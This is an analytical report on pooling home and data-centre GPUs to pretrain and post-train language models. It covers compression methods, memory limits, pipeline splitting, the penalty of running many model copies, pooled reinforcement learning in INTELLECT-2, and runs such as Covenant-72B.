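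*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the settings for a pooled model of 72 billion parameters. The nodes took 30 local steps per round, with β at 0.95 and α at 1 for most of the run. From each block of 4,096 values, a node sent the 64 largest at 2 bits each. It also had to send each value's position in the block, which takes 12 bits because 2¹² is 4,096. The positions therefore used six times as much data as the values. A block took 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, so the messages were 146 times smaller.

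Surprisingly, a model can learn well from so little. Sarfi and colleagues found that simply adding Top-k to DiLoCo gives poor results because it interferes with the momentum. SparseLoCo drops the momentum and relies on the leftovers, which do much the same job by carrying earlier changes forward. The table shows their results for the 512-million-parameter model on eight nodes, along with the total time each node would spend uploading at 60 Mbps. The time for data parallelism is shorter than in the estimate above because it covers only uploads, at 16 bits.

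| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total upload time | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 92 hours | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps, 8 bits | 163 | 512 MB | 3 hours | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, largest 3% of values | 163 | 17 MB | 6 minutes | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, largest 0.8% of values | 163 | 5 MB | 2 minutes | 2.79 |

Nodes can avoid much of the remaining wait by exchanging one part of the model while they train the rest. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging. Epoch AI estimates that overlapping the two would allow a model roughly twice as large. The gain is smaller than the roughly fivefold ratio of training time to exchange time because a larger model would need more computing power, which would shorten the training part of each round.

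A slow node needs less bandwidth than a fast one because it takes longer to produce each update. Charles and colleagues simulated a 10-billion-parameter model and found that, even with 300 local steps, nodes needed 500 Mbps to spend half their time computing. But they assumed 0.8 seconds per step, which would require a node the size of a small data centre. Schultheis and Alistarh measured 4,300 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090. With Covenant-72B's settings, including its 393,000 tokens per step, a round on that card would last 46 minutes, while uploading the compressed changes at 60 Mbps would take 26 seconds.

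Downloads are a bigger problem, because in Covenant-72B's scheme every node downloads every other node's messages. With 900 nodes and a 500 Mbps download speed, fetching the messages for a 7-billion-parameter model would take as long as the 46 minutes of training. A server could average the messages first, but with so many nodes the average would change almost every parameter, so it would no longer be a small message. At 8 bits per parameter it would be 7 GB, which takes about two minutes to download at that speed. For 10,000 nodes, the server would have to send 70 terabytes per round.

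Lidin and colleagues report an average exchange time of 70 seconds for 20 nodes, much faster than these sums would suggest. They assume limits of 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. At those speeds, uploading one message of about 2 GB for a model of 72 billion parameters would take 143 seconds, and downloading 19 such messages would take ten minutes. The actual connections were probably faster than the stated limits, so the 70-second average is a poor guide to what home connections could do.

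### Memory

In ordinary mixed-precision training, each parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that the current data call for
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages that AdamW keeps

A 24 GB card therefore holds about 1.5 billion parameters and an 8 GB card about 0.5 billion, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. This estimate fits what Schultheis and Alistarh found. Before they added their main memory savings, a 16 GB card could train a model with 0.5 billion parameters but not one with 1.5 billion.

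The LLMQ software can train much larger models by using the PC's main memory, which is slower than the card's but usually larger and much cheaper. It stores AdamW's averages at 16 bits instead of 32, and it discards most intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. It then moves nearly everything else to main memory, so that the card holds only two layers at a time, one it is working on and one in transit. With these savings, a 16 GB card can train a model of 7 billion parameters, an RTX 4090 can train 14 billion, and four RTX 4090s in one workstation can train 32 billion. The card loses little speed because working on each layer takes long enough for the next one to arrive.

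The 7-billion-parameter model takes 54 GB of main memory, which Schultheis and Alistarh describe as the limit even for a high-end gaming PC. A pooled run using SparseLoCo would need another 28 GB, at 16 bits per value, to store the unsent parts of earlier updates and a copy of the model from the start of the round. So a pool training a model this size would exclude many owners whose graphics cards are good enough.

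A machine that can hold a model may still be too slow to train it in a reasonable time. At 4,300 tokens per second, one RTX 4090 would need just over a year to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the compute-optimal 140 billion tokens. The workstation would need about six years for its 32-billion-parameter model. Pooling machines can cut these times, but under data parallelism it can't increase the maximum model size. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that the memory of the smallest machine a project admits sets that limit. Covenant-72B reached its size by requiring each participant to have at least eight B200s, data-centre chips that together cost about $50 an hour to rent.

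### Splitting the model between machines

A larger model has to be spread over several home computers. With pipeline parallelism, each computer needs enough memory for at least one layer. Long (2024) points out in *Decentralized Training Looms* that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB at 16 bits. Training needs eight times as much, or about 16 GB, which still fits on a 24 GB card.

The difficulty with a pipeline is the traffic between machines. Under data parallelism, nodes can train for many steps before they exchange anything, but in a pipeline every token has to pass through every machine. Each machine sends its activations (the output of its layers) to the next one, and later sends gradients back to the previous one.

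SWARM, a method from 2023, relies on slow uploads holding training back less as models grow. A layer's width is the number of values it passes on for each token. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but roughly quadruples the layer's parameters and computation. The table shows this for one layer on an average gaming card (40 trillion FLOP/s at a utilisation of 0.3) with a 60 Mbps upload. It assumes 12 × width² parameters per layer and 16 bits per value in each direction.

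| Width | Computing time per token | Sending time per token | Sending ÷ computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.10 milliseconds | 2.2 milliseconds | 22 |
| 8,192 | 0.40 milliseconds | 4.4 milliseconds | 11 |

Holding several layers on each machine improves the ratio further. SWARM also gives the same layers to several machines and sends work to whichever is free, so one slow or missing machine doesn't stop the rest. Long reports that SWARM trained a model of about 1.3 billion parameters over 200 Mbps connections at roughly half normal speed.

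At home upload speeds, though, the ratio of 11 has to fall below 1, and SWARM compressed activations only two- to fourfold. Compressing activations is riskier than compressing parameter changes. If compression leaves out part of a parameter change, the node can send it in the next round, but an error in an activation passes straight into the next layer and can grow from there.

Long's company, Pluralis Research, developed a stronger method called Protocol Models. It restricts what the layers can write to their output, so that all the activations lie in a small shared subspace. A machine then sends only the few numbers that locate an activation in that subspace, and the next machine rebuilds the full activation from them. This cuts traffic up to a hundredfold, but it gives nearly every layer less freedom to learn.

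*ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) leaves the layers unchanged and compresses activations only where they pass from one machine to another. A small trained network compresses the activation before sending, and another expands it on arrival. A fixed part of the activation bypasses both networks unchanged, which gives the training signal a clear path through the whole model. SWARM's compression lacks this bypass and did worse in the paper's tests.

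Pluralis reported little or no loss of quality, but Aboudib and colleagues trained for longer and found that every method clearly reduced quality, including their own, ResBM. With models of 2 and 3.5 billion parameters split into eight or more stages, ResBM's loss stayed 0.24 to 0.30 above that of an uncompressed model. The gap for the Pluralis method grew to between 0.40 and 0.45. Aboudib and colleagues work for Macrocosmos, which competes with Pluralis, but they used Pluralis's own code, and their finding is fairly credible because it also counts against their own method.

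Cruz, who co-wrote the ResBM paper, nevertheless calls the compression lossless in his report on Orion-100B, a short test with a 100-billion-parameter model. The test shows that the traffic is manageable. Compressing the data 64-fold shrank each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 MB, which at 60 Mbps would cut the transfer time from 19 seconds to 0.3. The test ran at about 65% of data-centre speed, but it used data-centre chips and had a median upload speed of 856 Mbps.

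Two other approaches avoid sending every activation through a long chain of machines. Learning@home and SPES, which Epoch AI describes, put different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different nodes, so each node needs room only for its own experts and the parts of the model that all tokens use. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) gives each block of layers its own training task, so that it can learn without waiting for the others. A small model trained this way to predict text one byte at a time reached a loss of 1.36, against about 1.32 with ordinary training. That is encouraging, but the model was too small to show whether the method works for a large one.

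### The number of machines

Training many separate copies of a model carries an efficiency penalty. The usual estimate comes from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies. They fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of copies M:

**L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116**

More copies raise the loss, but a larger model trained on proportionally more text lowers it. To cancel the effect of M copies, the model's size N has to grow by a factor of M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or M^0.118. Compute-optimal training compute grows with N², so the compute needed increases by a factor of M^0.236, which is 1.6 for eight copies and 8.8 for 10,000.

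Epoch AI bases its penalty of 6 for 10,000 nodes on the same study. It assumes that every eightfold increase costs a factor of 1.5, and 10,000 is 8 to the power of 4.43:

**1.5^4.43 ≈ 6**

The two readings hardly differ at eight copies but differ by almost half at 10,000. Neither has any data behind it beyond eight copies.

Researchers have since tested up to 128 copies, though only with small models. They report losses, which have to be converted into compute. In the fit by Charles and colleagues for ordinary data-parallel training, offsetting a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more compute. The table compounds this rate and compares the results with Epoch AI's trend. The larger penalties are very rough estimates.

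| Method and study | Model size | Copies | Extra loss | Penalty | Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| DiLoCo, Horoi and colleagues | 512 million | 64 | 8.7% | 6 | 2.3 |
| IsoLoCo, Horoi and colleagues | 512 million | 64 | 3.2% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| DiLoCo, Horoi and colleagues | 178 million | 128 | 16.5% | 25 | 2.6 |
| IsoLoCo, Horoi and colleagues | 178 million | 128 | 9.7% | 7 | 2.6 |

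IsoLoCo changes how the nodes combine their updates, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the rest. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, instead replaced AdamW on each node. With 96 copies of a 512-million-parameter model, AdamW's loss was 12% higher than in a single data-parallel run, but the loss of an alternative called SPlus was only about 2% higher. The 2% figure understates the gap, because it comes from a comparison with a data-parallel run that also used SPlus, and a data centre would choose a better rule. SPlus's loss was 3.9% higher than the best data-parallel result in the study, which means a penalty of about 2.2.

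With many copies, the standard version of DiLoCo does far worse than Epoch AI's trend suggests, while the best new method matches the trend almost exactly. Extending the trend to 10,000 copies is probably still too optimistic for models this small, because SPlus's loss rises more steeply between 64 and 96 copies than it does below 64.

Training with several copies should harm larger models less. In tests by Charles and colleagues, using eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% at 35 million parameters and by 1.1% at 2.4 billion. This improvement may not continue as models grow further. With four copies, the increase was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2% at 4 billion and 0.3% at 10 billion.

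Faster internet connections would remove only a small part of the penalty. When Belilovsky and colleagues had 64 nodes average their models after every step, AdamW's loss was still 9.6% too high, compared with 11.4% when they averaged every 30 steps. Most of the penalty arises because each node computes its update from a small and therefore noisy sample of text.

That problem gets much worse with 10,000 copies. The 512-million-parameter runs used about 2 million tokens per step, which would leave each copy with 200. DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens per step would leave each with 6,300. With 6,300 tokens per step, 30 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090 would take 44 seconds instead of the 46 minutes calculated earlier, and a 26-second upload would no longer be negligible. The pool would need hundreds of local steps per round, which would reduce the model's quality further.

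With the best current methods, a penalty of 2 to 3 seems reasonable for about a hundred copies. For 10,000 copies, Epoch AI's figure of 6 is a fair middle guess, but 10 or more is quite possible.

Splitting the model across PCs reduces the penalty because it leaves fewer copies. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter would fill about 47 cards with 24 GB each. Ten thousand such PCs would then hold some 210 copies, and the penalty on Epoch AI's trend would be 2.8 instead of 6. But compressing the activations has its own penalty. If the uncompressed model's loss is between 2.5 and 3, ResBM's gap of 0.24 to 0.30 would take roughly five to ten times the compute to close. For now, splitting a model probably wastes more computing than it saves, and the main reason to do it is that the model won't otherwise fit.

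### Slow and missing machines

If all nodes have to finish the same number of steps, the fastest ones wait for the slowest. Covenant-72B gave every node 20 minutes per round instead. Projects can also leave out late results, but that wastes work. On average, Covenant-72B used the results of 16.9 of its 24.4 active nodes. About 30% of submissions went unused, partly because it capped the number used at 20 and rejected poor or suspicious work.

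Toth and Oprisa simulated the choice between waiting for slow machines and moving on without them. When 86% of updates arrived in time, the model was as good as if all of them had, but the run took almost five times as long. With shorter deadlines, the run finished sooner but the model was worse, and quality dropped sharply once fewer than about 60% of updates arrived. Epoch AI considers uneven and unreliable machines a solvable engineering problem. That seems right for keeping a run going, but the lost time and discarded work still reduce what the pool can train.

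## Which parts of training suit home computers best?

Home computers are best suited to generating the text that a model learns from. A 24 GB card can generate text with a model of 32 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the largest model it can train, and it only has to send back the text. Pools have done this work since early 2025, but the best-known resulting model, INTELLECT-2, was hardly better than the model it started from.

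### How reinforcement learning divides the work

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the stage behind all the estimates so far, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers make it more useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. One round of a common method, GRPO, has four steps:

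1. The model writes several attempts at each task.
2. A program scores every attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software compares attempts at the same task and adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely.
4. The machines that write attempts receive the updated model.

Only the third step needs the constant exchange of updates that makes pretraining hard over the internet. The first step splits into separate jobs, much like SETI@home's.

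Writing is also a large part of the work. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) calls it particularly resource-intensive because the model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. By the 6ND rule, writing a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on it, but Epoch AI points out that it takes more GPU time because the chip is mostly waiting for memory. This helps home cards because, by Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 4090 has a sixth of an H100's training speed but nearly a third of its memory speed.

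Kryś and colleagues write that RL can easily involve 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass. That ratio overstates the imbalance if it counts each generated token as a separate forward pass, since one backward pass can cover all the tokens in an attempt.

### INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe two weeks of pooled RL organised by Prime Intellect. They started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The tasks were 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming problems. Three groups of machines shared the work:

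- **Writing nodes**, which anyone could contribute, downloaded the model and wrote attempts.
- **Checking nodes** tested whether the writing nodes had done the work honestly.
- **Training nodes**, a trusted cluster, computed the updates.

Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 tasks. If every attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, the longest target length, a whole round would come to 164 MB at about 4 bytes per token. A single home connection could upload that in 22 seconds.

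Sending the updated model to the writing nodes was much slower. The files totaled 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to send, at about 590 Mbps. A home connection with a download speed of 100 Mbps would need 83 minutes. To avoid waiting, the nodes kept writing with a copy that was two or more rounds old. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using copies up to four rounds old did no visible harm. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that RL systems increasingly train on attempts from earlier versions of the model.

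The downloads could become much smaller. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that a round of RL typically changes only 1 to 3% of a model's parameters at 16-bit precision, because most of the adjustments are too small to change the rounded values. Sending only the changed values reduced the transfer 79-fold for a model with 8 billion parameters. The same saving would shrink INTELLECT-2's 62 GB download to 0.8 GB, which would take about a minute at 100 Mbps. The tests used data-centre GPUs with connections of 1 to 10 Gbps, so home use remains untested.

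Checking a node's work is much faster than repeating it. As a node generates text, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, which slows it by about 1%. A checking node then processes the finished text all at once, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compares the fingerprints. Other tests catch nodes that stop early to reduce computation or use a smaller model. The software also assigns the tasks, so nobody can choose easy ones. A node that fails loses its reward and is removed from the pool.

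According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the writing side used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as the training side, partly because the software discarded any group of attempts that all got the same score, since comparing them would teach the model nothing. If 4.5 is the ratio of arithmetic actually done, the nodes wrote more than 13 tokens for every token used in training, so the software must have discarded most of the attempts. Otherwise, the figure reflects the chips' capacity rather than the work they did.

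### Did pooling improve the model?

Jaghouar and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gains are small enough to be chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one extra correct answer. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested many models under identical conditions, running the smallest tests ten times each, and found "no meaningful improvement" in INTELLECT-2 over QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues cite the same retest but go further, writing that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than its base model.

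Pooling probably wasn't the main reason INTELLECT-2 improved so little on QwQ-32B. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most of the early RL methods they retested brought little or no reliable gain to models that already reasoned well. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL, and Prime Intellect concedes in its *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) that this made large improvements difficult. INTELLECT-2 also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which Jaghouar and colleagues attribute partly to the short runs. The project is therefore good evidence that strangers' machines can supply usable attempts, but it gives very little support to the idea that a pool can improve a strong model.

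The pool was modest. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes, while the paper acknowledges 18 contributors by name. The run was still the largest pooled RL effort at the end of 2025, and there is no clear sign of a larger one since. Prime Intellect trained the successor model, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

### Pooled data generation

Writing training data in advance is even easier to split among home computers. The model that writes the data doesn't change during the job, so each node downloads its part of the model only once, and results that arrive late are just as useful. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) describes 2 million worked solutions that contributors generated with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs produced 4 million more in three days, using a range of models.

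Developers can use this data to train a smaller model to imitate the best solutions, and they can use the success rates of weaker models to judge how hard each task is. Difficulty matters a great deal in RL. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of maths problems, it barely improved, but it improved significantly once they removed the problems it nearly always failed or solved more than half the time.

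Imitation also has better evidence behind it than pooled RL. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that training on solutions from larger models gave the most reliable gains of the methods they tested, including at 32 billion parameters. But imitation mostly passes on skills the larger model already has, so it is better for producing good small models than for overtaking the best large ones.

Home cards did only a small part of the work in SYNTHETIC-2. At least 736 of the GPUs were H100s or the newer H200s, which have more memory. If the other 517 were all RTX 4090s, they had about 15% of the pool's combined memory bandwidth.

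Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) explains that the software ran models too large for one machine by pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers across several machines. In principle this lets gaming cards help run DeepSeek-R1, but Prime Intellect's published example for that model uses either eight H200s or two machines with eight A100s or H100s each. Checking the work took about a twenty-fifth as much computing as producing it.

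### The whole model has to fit

Every writing node, or small group of nodes, must hold the whole model. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while writing takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision or half a byte at 4-bit. The table gives the fewest cards that can hold the parameters alone at 4 bits.

| Model size | Memory at 4 bits | 16 GB cards | 24 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|
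| 32 billion | 16 GB | 1, completely full | 1 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 336 GB | 21 | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 32 | 21 |

A card also needs room for the key-value cache, which stores data about the text so far and takes about 0.26 MB per token in QwQ-32B. A 16 GB card therefore can't run a 32-billion-parameter model alone. A 24 GB card has 8 GB left after loading the model, enough for three full attempts of 10,000 tokens, or perhaps six at different stages. An RTX 4090 can read its whole memory about 42 times a second, and each read adds one token to each attempt, so it could generate at most 130 to 250 tokens a second in total.

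INTELLECT-2 ran the model at 16 bits rather than 4, which takes 64 GB, or at least three 24 GB cards. Its checks would have rejected a 4-bit copy as the wrong model. A pool of computers with one gaming card each would need checking nodes that use the same 4-bit copy, and the training software would have to tolerate attempts generated by a model slightly different from the one being trained.

A trillion-parameter model is far harder to run this way. Each token has to pass through at least 21 home computers before the model can start on the next. If each transfer takes 30 milliseconds, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes an hour and three quarters. The group can generate many attempts at once, but at INTELLECT-2's pace each one would be about four or five rounds out of date by the time it was finished, which is at or beyond the longest delay Jaghouar and colleagues tested. At the dropout rate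 in Salad's test, a group of 21 would also lose a machine every four to five hours.

Some home computers avoid the problem, but few people own one. Kryś and colleagues note that Apple's M3 Ultra, with up to 512 GB of memory, can run DeepSeek-R1 by itself.

### How much this adds to what a pool can do

Leading companies publish little about how they divide their compute, so the share spent on RL and data generation is uncertain, but it is large enough to strain their data centres. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) reports that a single RL job can need more chips than one cluster can provide. Ruan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the coding company Cursor, whose RL job used GPUs in three regions. If a company spent half its compute on RL, and writing text took four fifths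 of that as in INTELLECT-2, 40% of its compute would go to work that needs little communication. Home computers could do that work only if the model fitted on them.

A pool gains more by starting from an existing open-weight model, because someone else has already done the pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13 times the useful compute the example pool of 10,000 gaming PCs would deliver in a hundred days.

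Even a small pool could do RL on a 32-billion-parameter model. INTELLECT-2's main run took about 29 minutes per round to collect enough attempts. If each attempt was 10,000 tokens long, generating 4,096 of them in that time would require roughly 90 to 190 RTX 4090s at the speeds above. If owners of 24 GB cards volunteered at Folding@home's pre-pandemic rate, about 780 cards would join and about 440 would be available at any time. Those 440 could generate two to five times as many attempts as a round uses, so some could be discarded.

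The pool would still need a data centre for the updates. At 16 bytes per parameter, training 32 billion parameters takes 512 GB of memory, which requires at least seven 80 GB H100s. Renting them at $2.70 an hour each costs about $19 an hour. A trillion parameters would need at least 200 H100s, which would cost about $540 an hour, or $13,000 a day.

Newer kinds of RL may also suit home computers less well. Many tasks now require a model to use software over many steps, and each attempt needs its own isolated computer environment. Cursor's job ran hundreds of thousands of these environments on ordinary processors across four regions. INTELLECT-2's nodes ran only simple programs written by the model, and Jaghouar and colleagues warn that more complex tasks would need stronger isolation to protect the contributors' machines.

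## What have pooled runs trained so far, and on whose hardware?

The largest model a pool has finished pretraining is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Each participant needed a server with eight data-centre chips. The largest finished run on mostly consumer GPUs trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, using about an eighteenth of Covenant-72B's compute, and its organiser supplied much of that compute.

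Volunteers trained much smaller models together in 2021 and 2022. The table lists the main runs since then, with compute calculated by the 6ND rule. Most of the figures come from Lidin and colleagues, Cruz, Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, and *Agora* by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026).

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Machines | Who could join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
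| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s in 14 nodes | Approved participants | Slightly below LLaMA-2-7B |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Servers able to hold the whole model | Approved participants | Chance level on exam questions |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | Anyone with a 16 GB card | A quarter of the compute-optimal text |
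| Covenant-72B | September 2025 to March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 nodes at a time, each with 8 B200s | Anyone with such a server | Close to LLaMA-2-70B |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, plus Pluralis's own | Anyone with a fast enough machine and connection | Close to a data-centre run |
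| Orion-100B | June 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s in five data centres | Nobody from outside | Stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home and rented GPUs | Pluralis's community | A test of new software |
| CrowdGPT | December 2026 | About 0.5 billion | Just started | – | Volunteers' computers | Anyone | Eight contributors shown |

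### The first large runs

At its launch, INTELLECT-1 did not accept supporters' own computers. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that people could contribute only by using Prime Intellect's platform to rent H100s the company had selected.

Nous Research, a developer of open models, organised the Consilience 40B training run on Psyche, the network it describes in *Democratizing AI*. An earlier Nous run, with 15 billion parameters, used hardware from Oracle, Lambda Labs, Crusoe Cloud and other data-centre operators, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*. Every Consilience node had to hold the whole model, which at 16 bytes per parameter takes 640 GB, the memory of eight 80 GB H100s. Nous's training method probably needs somewhat less, but still far more than any gaming PC has.

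Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. Something other than pooling may explain the lower scores. Consilience's training text included a lot of computer code and many languages besides English, neither of which helps much with English exam questions. Lidin and colleagues also tested a version from the first stage of training, and they describe the run as ongoing.

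### Covenant-72B

The start-up Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network divided into subnets that each pay participants for one kind of work. The run started on 12 September 2025. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, anyone could join without approval but needed at least eight B200s, or equivalent chips, to be competitive.

Because strangers were sending in updates, the project needed a way to reject bad ones. In each round, a program called Gauntlet tested some of the nodes by measuring the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a node's update. The more the loss fell, the higher the node's score. Gauntlet also checked whether the update helped more on the text assigned to that node or on other text. If it helped more on other text, the node had probably copied someone's work or ignored its assignment, and it received a negative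 score. The project combined these scores into a running ranking, which determined whose updates counted and how much each participant earned. It also scaled down unusually large updates so no single node could dominate the average.

Testing an update on a small sample takes much less computation than repeating each node's 20 minutes of training. The test shows only whether the update helps, not exactly how the participant produced it. Covenant AI couldn't count the training tokens exactly because participants could change their software to process more text, so it estimated the total from the number of nodes and their expected speed.

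#### How many people took part

Published counts range from about 20 to more than 70 participants because they measure different things. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, gives about 20, which is close to the average of 16.9 nodes whose updates the project used each round. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* gives more than 70, which is the total over the whole run. The true total could be higher, because a registration on Bittensor can pass to a new owner. The average of 16.9 is the right number for estimating the size of the pool, and it means about 135 B200s were doing useful work at any time.

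By Nvidia's specifications, those chips have the same 16-bit peak speed as about 300 H100s or 1,800 RTX 4090s. Even after shrinking, Folding@home had more than three times as many graphics cards in October 2025. Gaming PCs could not join Covenant-72B, mainly because they lacked the memory to hold the model.

BlockEden.xyz describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections and reports that Nvidia's chief executive compared the project to Folding@home. Both projects have open sign-up, but the comparison is misleading about the hardware, since very few people have eight B200s at home.

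#### How well the run used its chips

Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of about 94.5%, which is the share of time that nodes spent training instead of exchanging updates. The nodes used a much smaller share of their chips' peak speed. Each node was expected to process 11.8 million tokens per 20-minute round, which takes 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6ND rule, about 24% of what eight B200s could do in that time at their 16-bit peak.

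At that pace, an average of 16.9 nodes would need about 80 days of uninterrupted rounds to process 1.1 trillion tokens. Renting the chips for the average of 24.4 active nodes over that time would cost about $2.3 million at $50 an hour per node. Covenant AI announced the finished model on 10 March 2026, six months after the start, so the run probably had long interruptions or was slower for part of that time.

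The team also had to change the training plan because there were too few participants. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters during training, following a schedule that assumes a certain number of steps. Covenant-72B had fewer nodes than planned, so each step covered less text and the model needed more steps to reach its token target. Around step 80,000, the team therefore stopped shrinking the adjustments for 13,500 steps, then resumed the schedule. At about step 110,000, the loss stopped falling as it should, and the team found that applying only 65% of each round's average update helped.

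#### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B alongside the two earlier pooled models and two models from ordinary data centres. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from the open-source project LLM360, and LLaMA-2-70B is a Meta model from 2023. The scores are percentages of correct answers, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B |
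|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely next sentence) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
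| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It used less training compute than either model. The 6ND rule gives 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for K2 and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for LLaMA-2-70B.

These results don't show that pooling made training more efficient, because the models also differ in their training text, how they divide text into tokens, their training methods and the amount of text they saw. Covenant-72B trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text that did not exist when Meta trained LLaMA-2. In its final phase it also trained on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, about a quarter of which was instructions and answers. Lidin and colleagues call the comparisons "not fully controlled".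 A fair test would require training the same model on the same text in a data centre, which would cost millions of dollars for a model of this size.

The scores show that a pool of strangers' servers can produce a competent large model, though this one was well behind the leading models of its time. Clark calls it a standard model that people would have been happy to use in 2023 or 2024 but that seemed old-fashioned in 2026.

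### What became of the trillion-parameter run

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 10 April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, known as Const, of centrally controlling the network. Dare also sold about $10 million of Bittensor's cryptocurrency. Other participants restarted Covenant AI's subnets from the published code. Teutonic, the successor on Subnet 3, then announced a training run for a trillion-parameter model, planned for the second half of May, according to BlockEden.xyz.

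There is no sign that this run took place. Steeves had also replaced pooled training with a contest. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports his view that the old system, which he had originally written, forced everyone to use the same hardware and left them little room to improve the training. In the contest, anyone may download the current best model, train it further by any method and submit the result. If the submitted model has a clearly lower loss, it becomes the new best model, and its maker collects the subnet's rewards until someone else wins.

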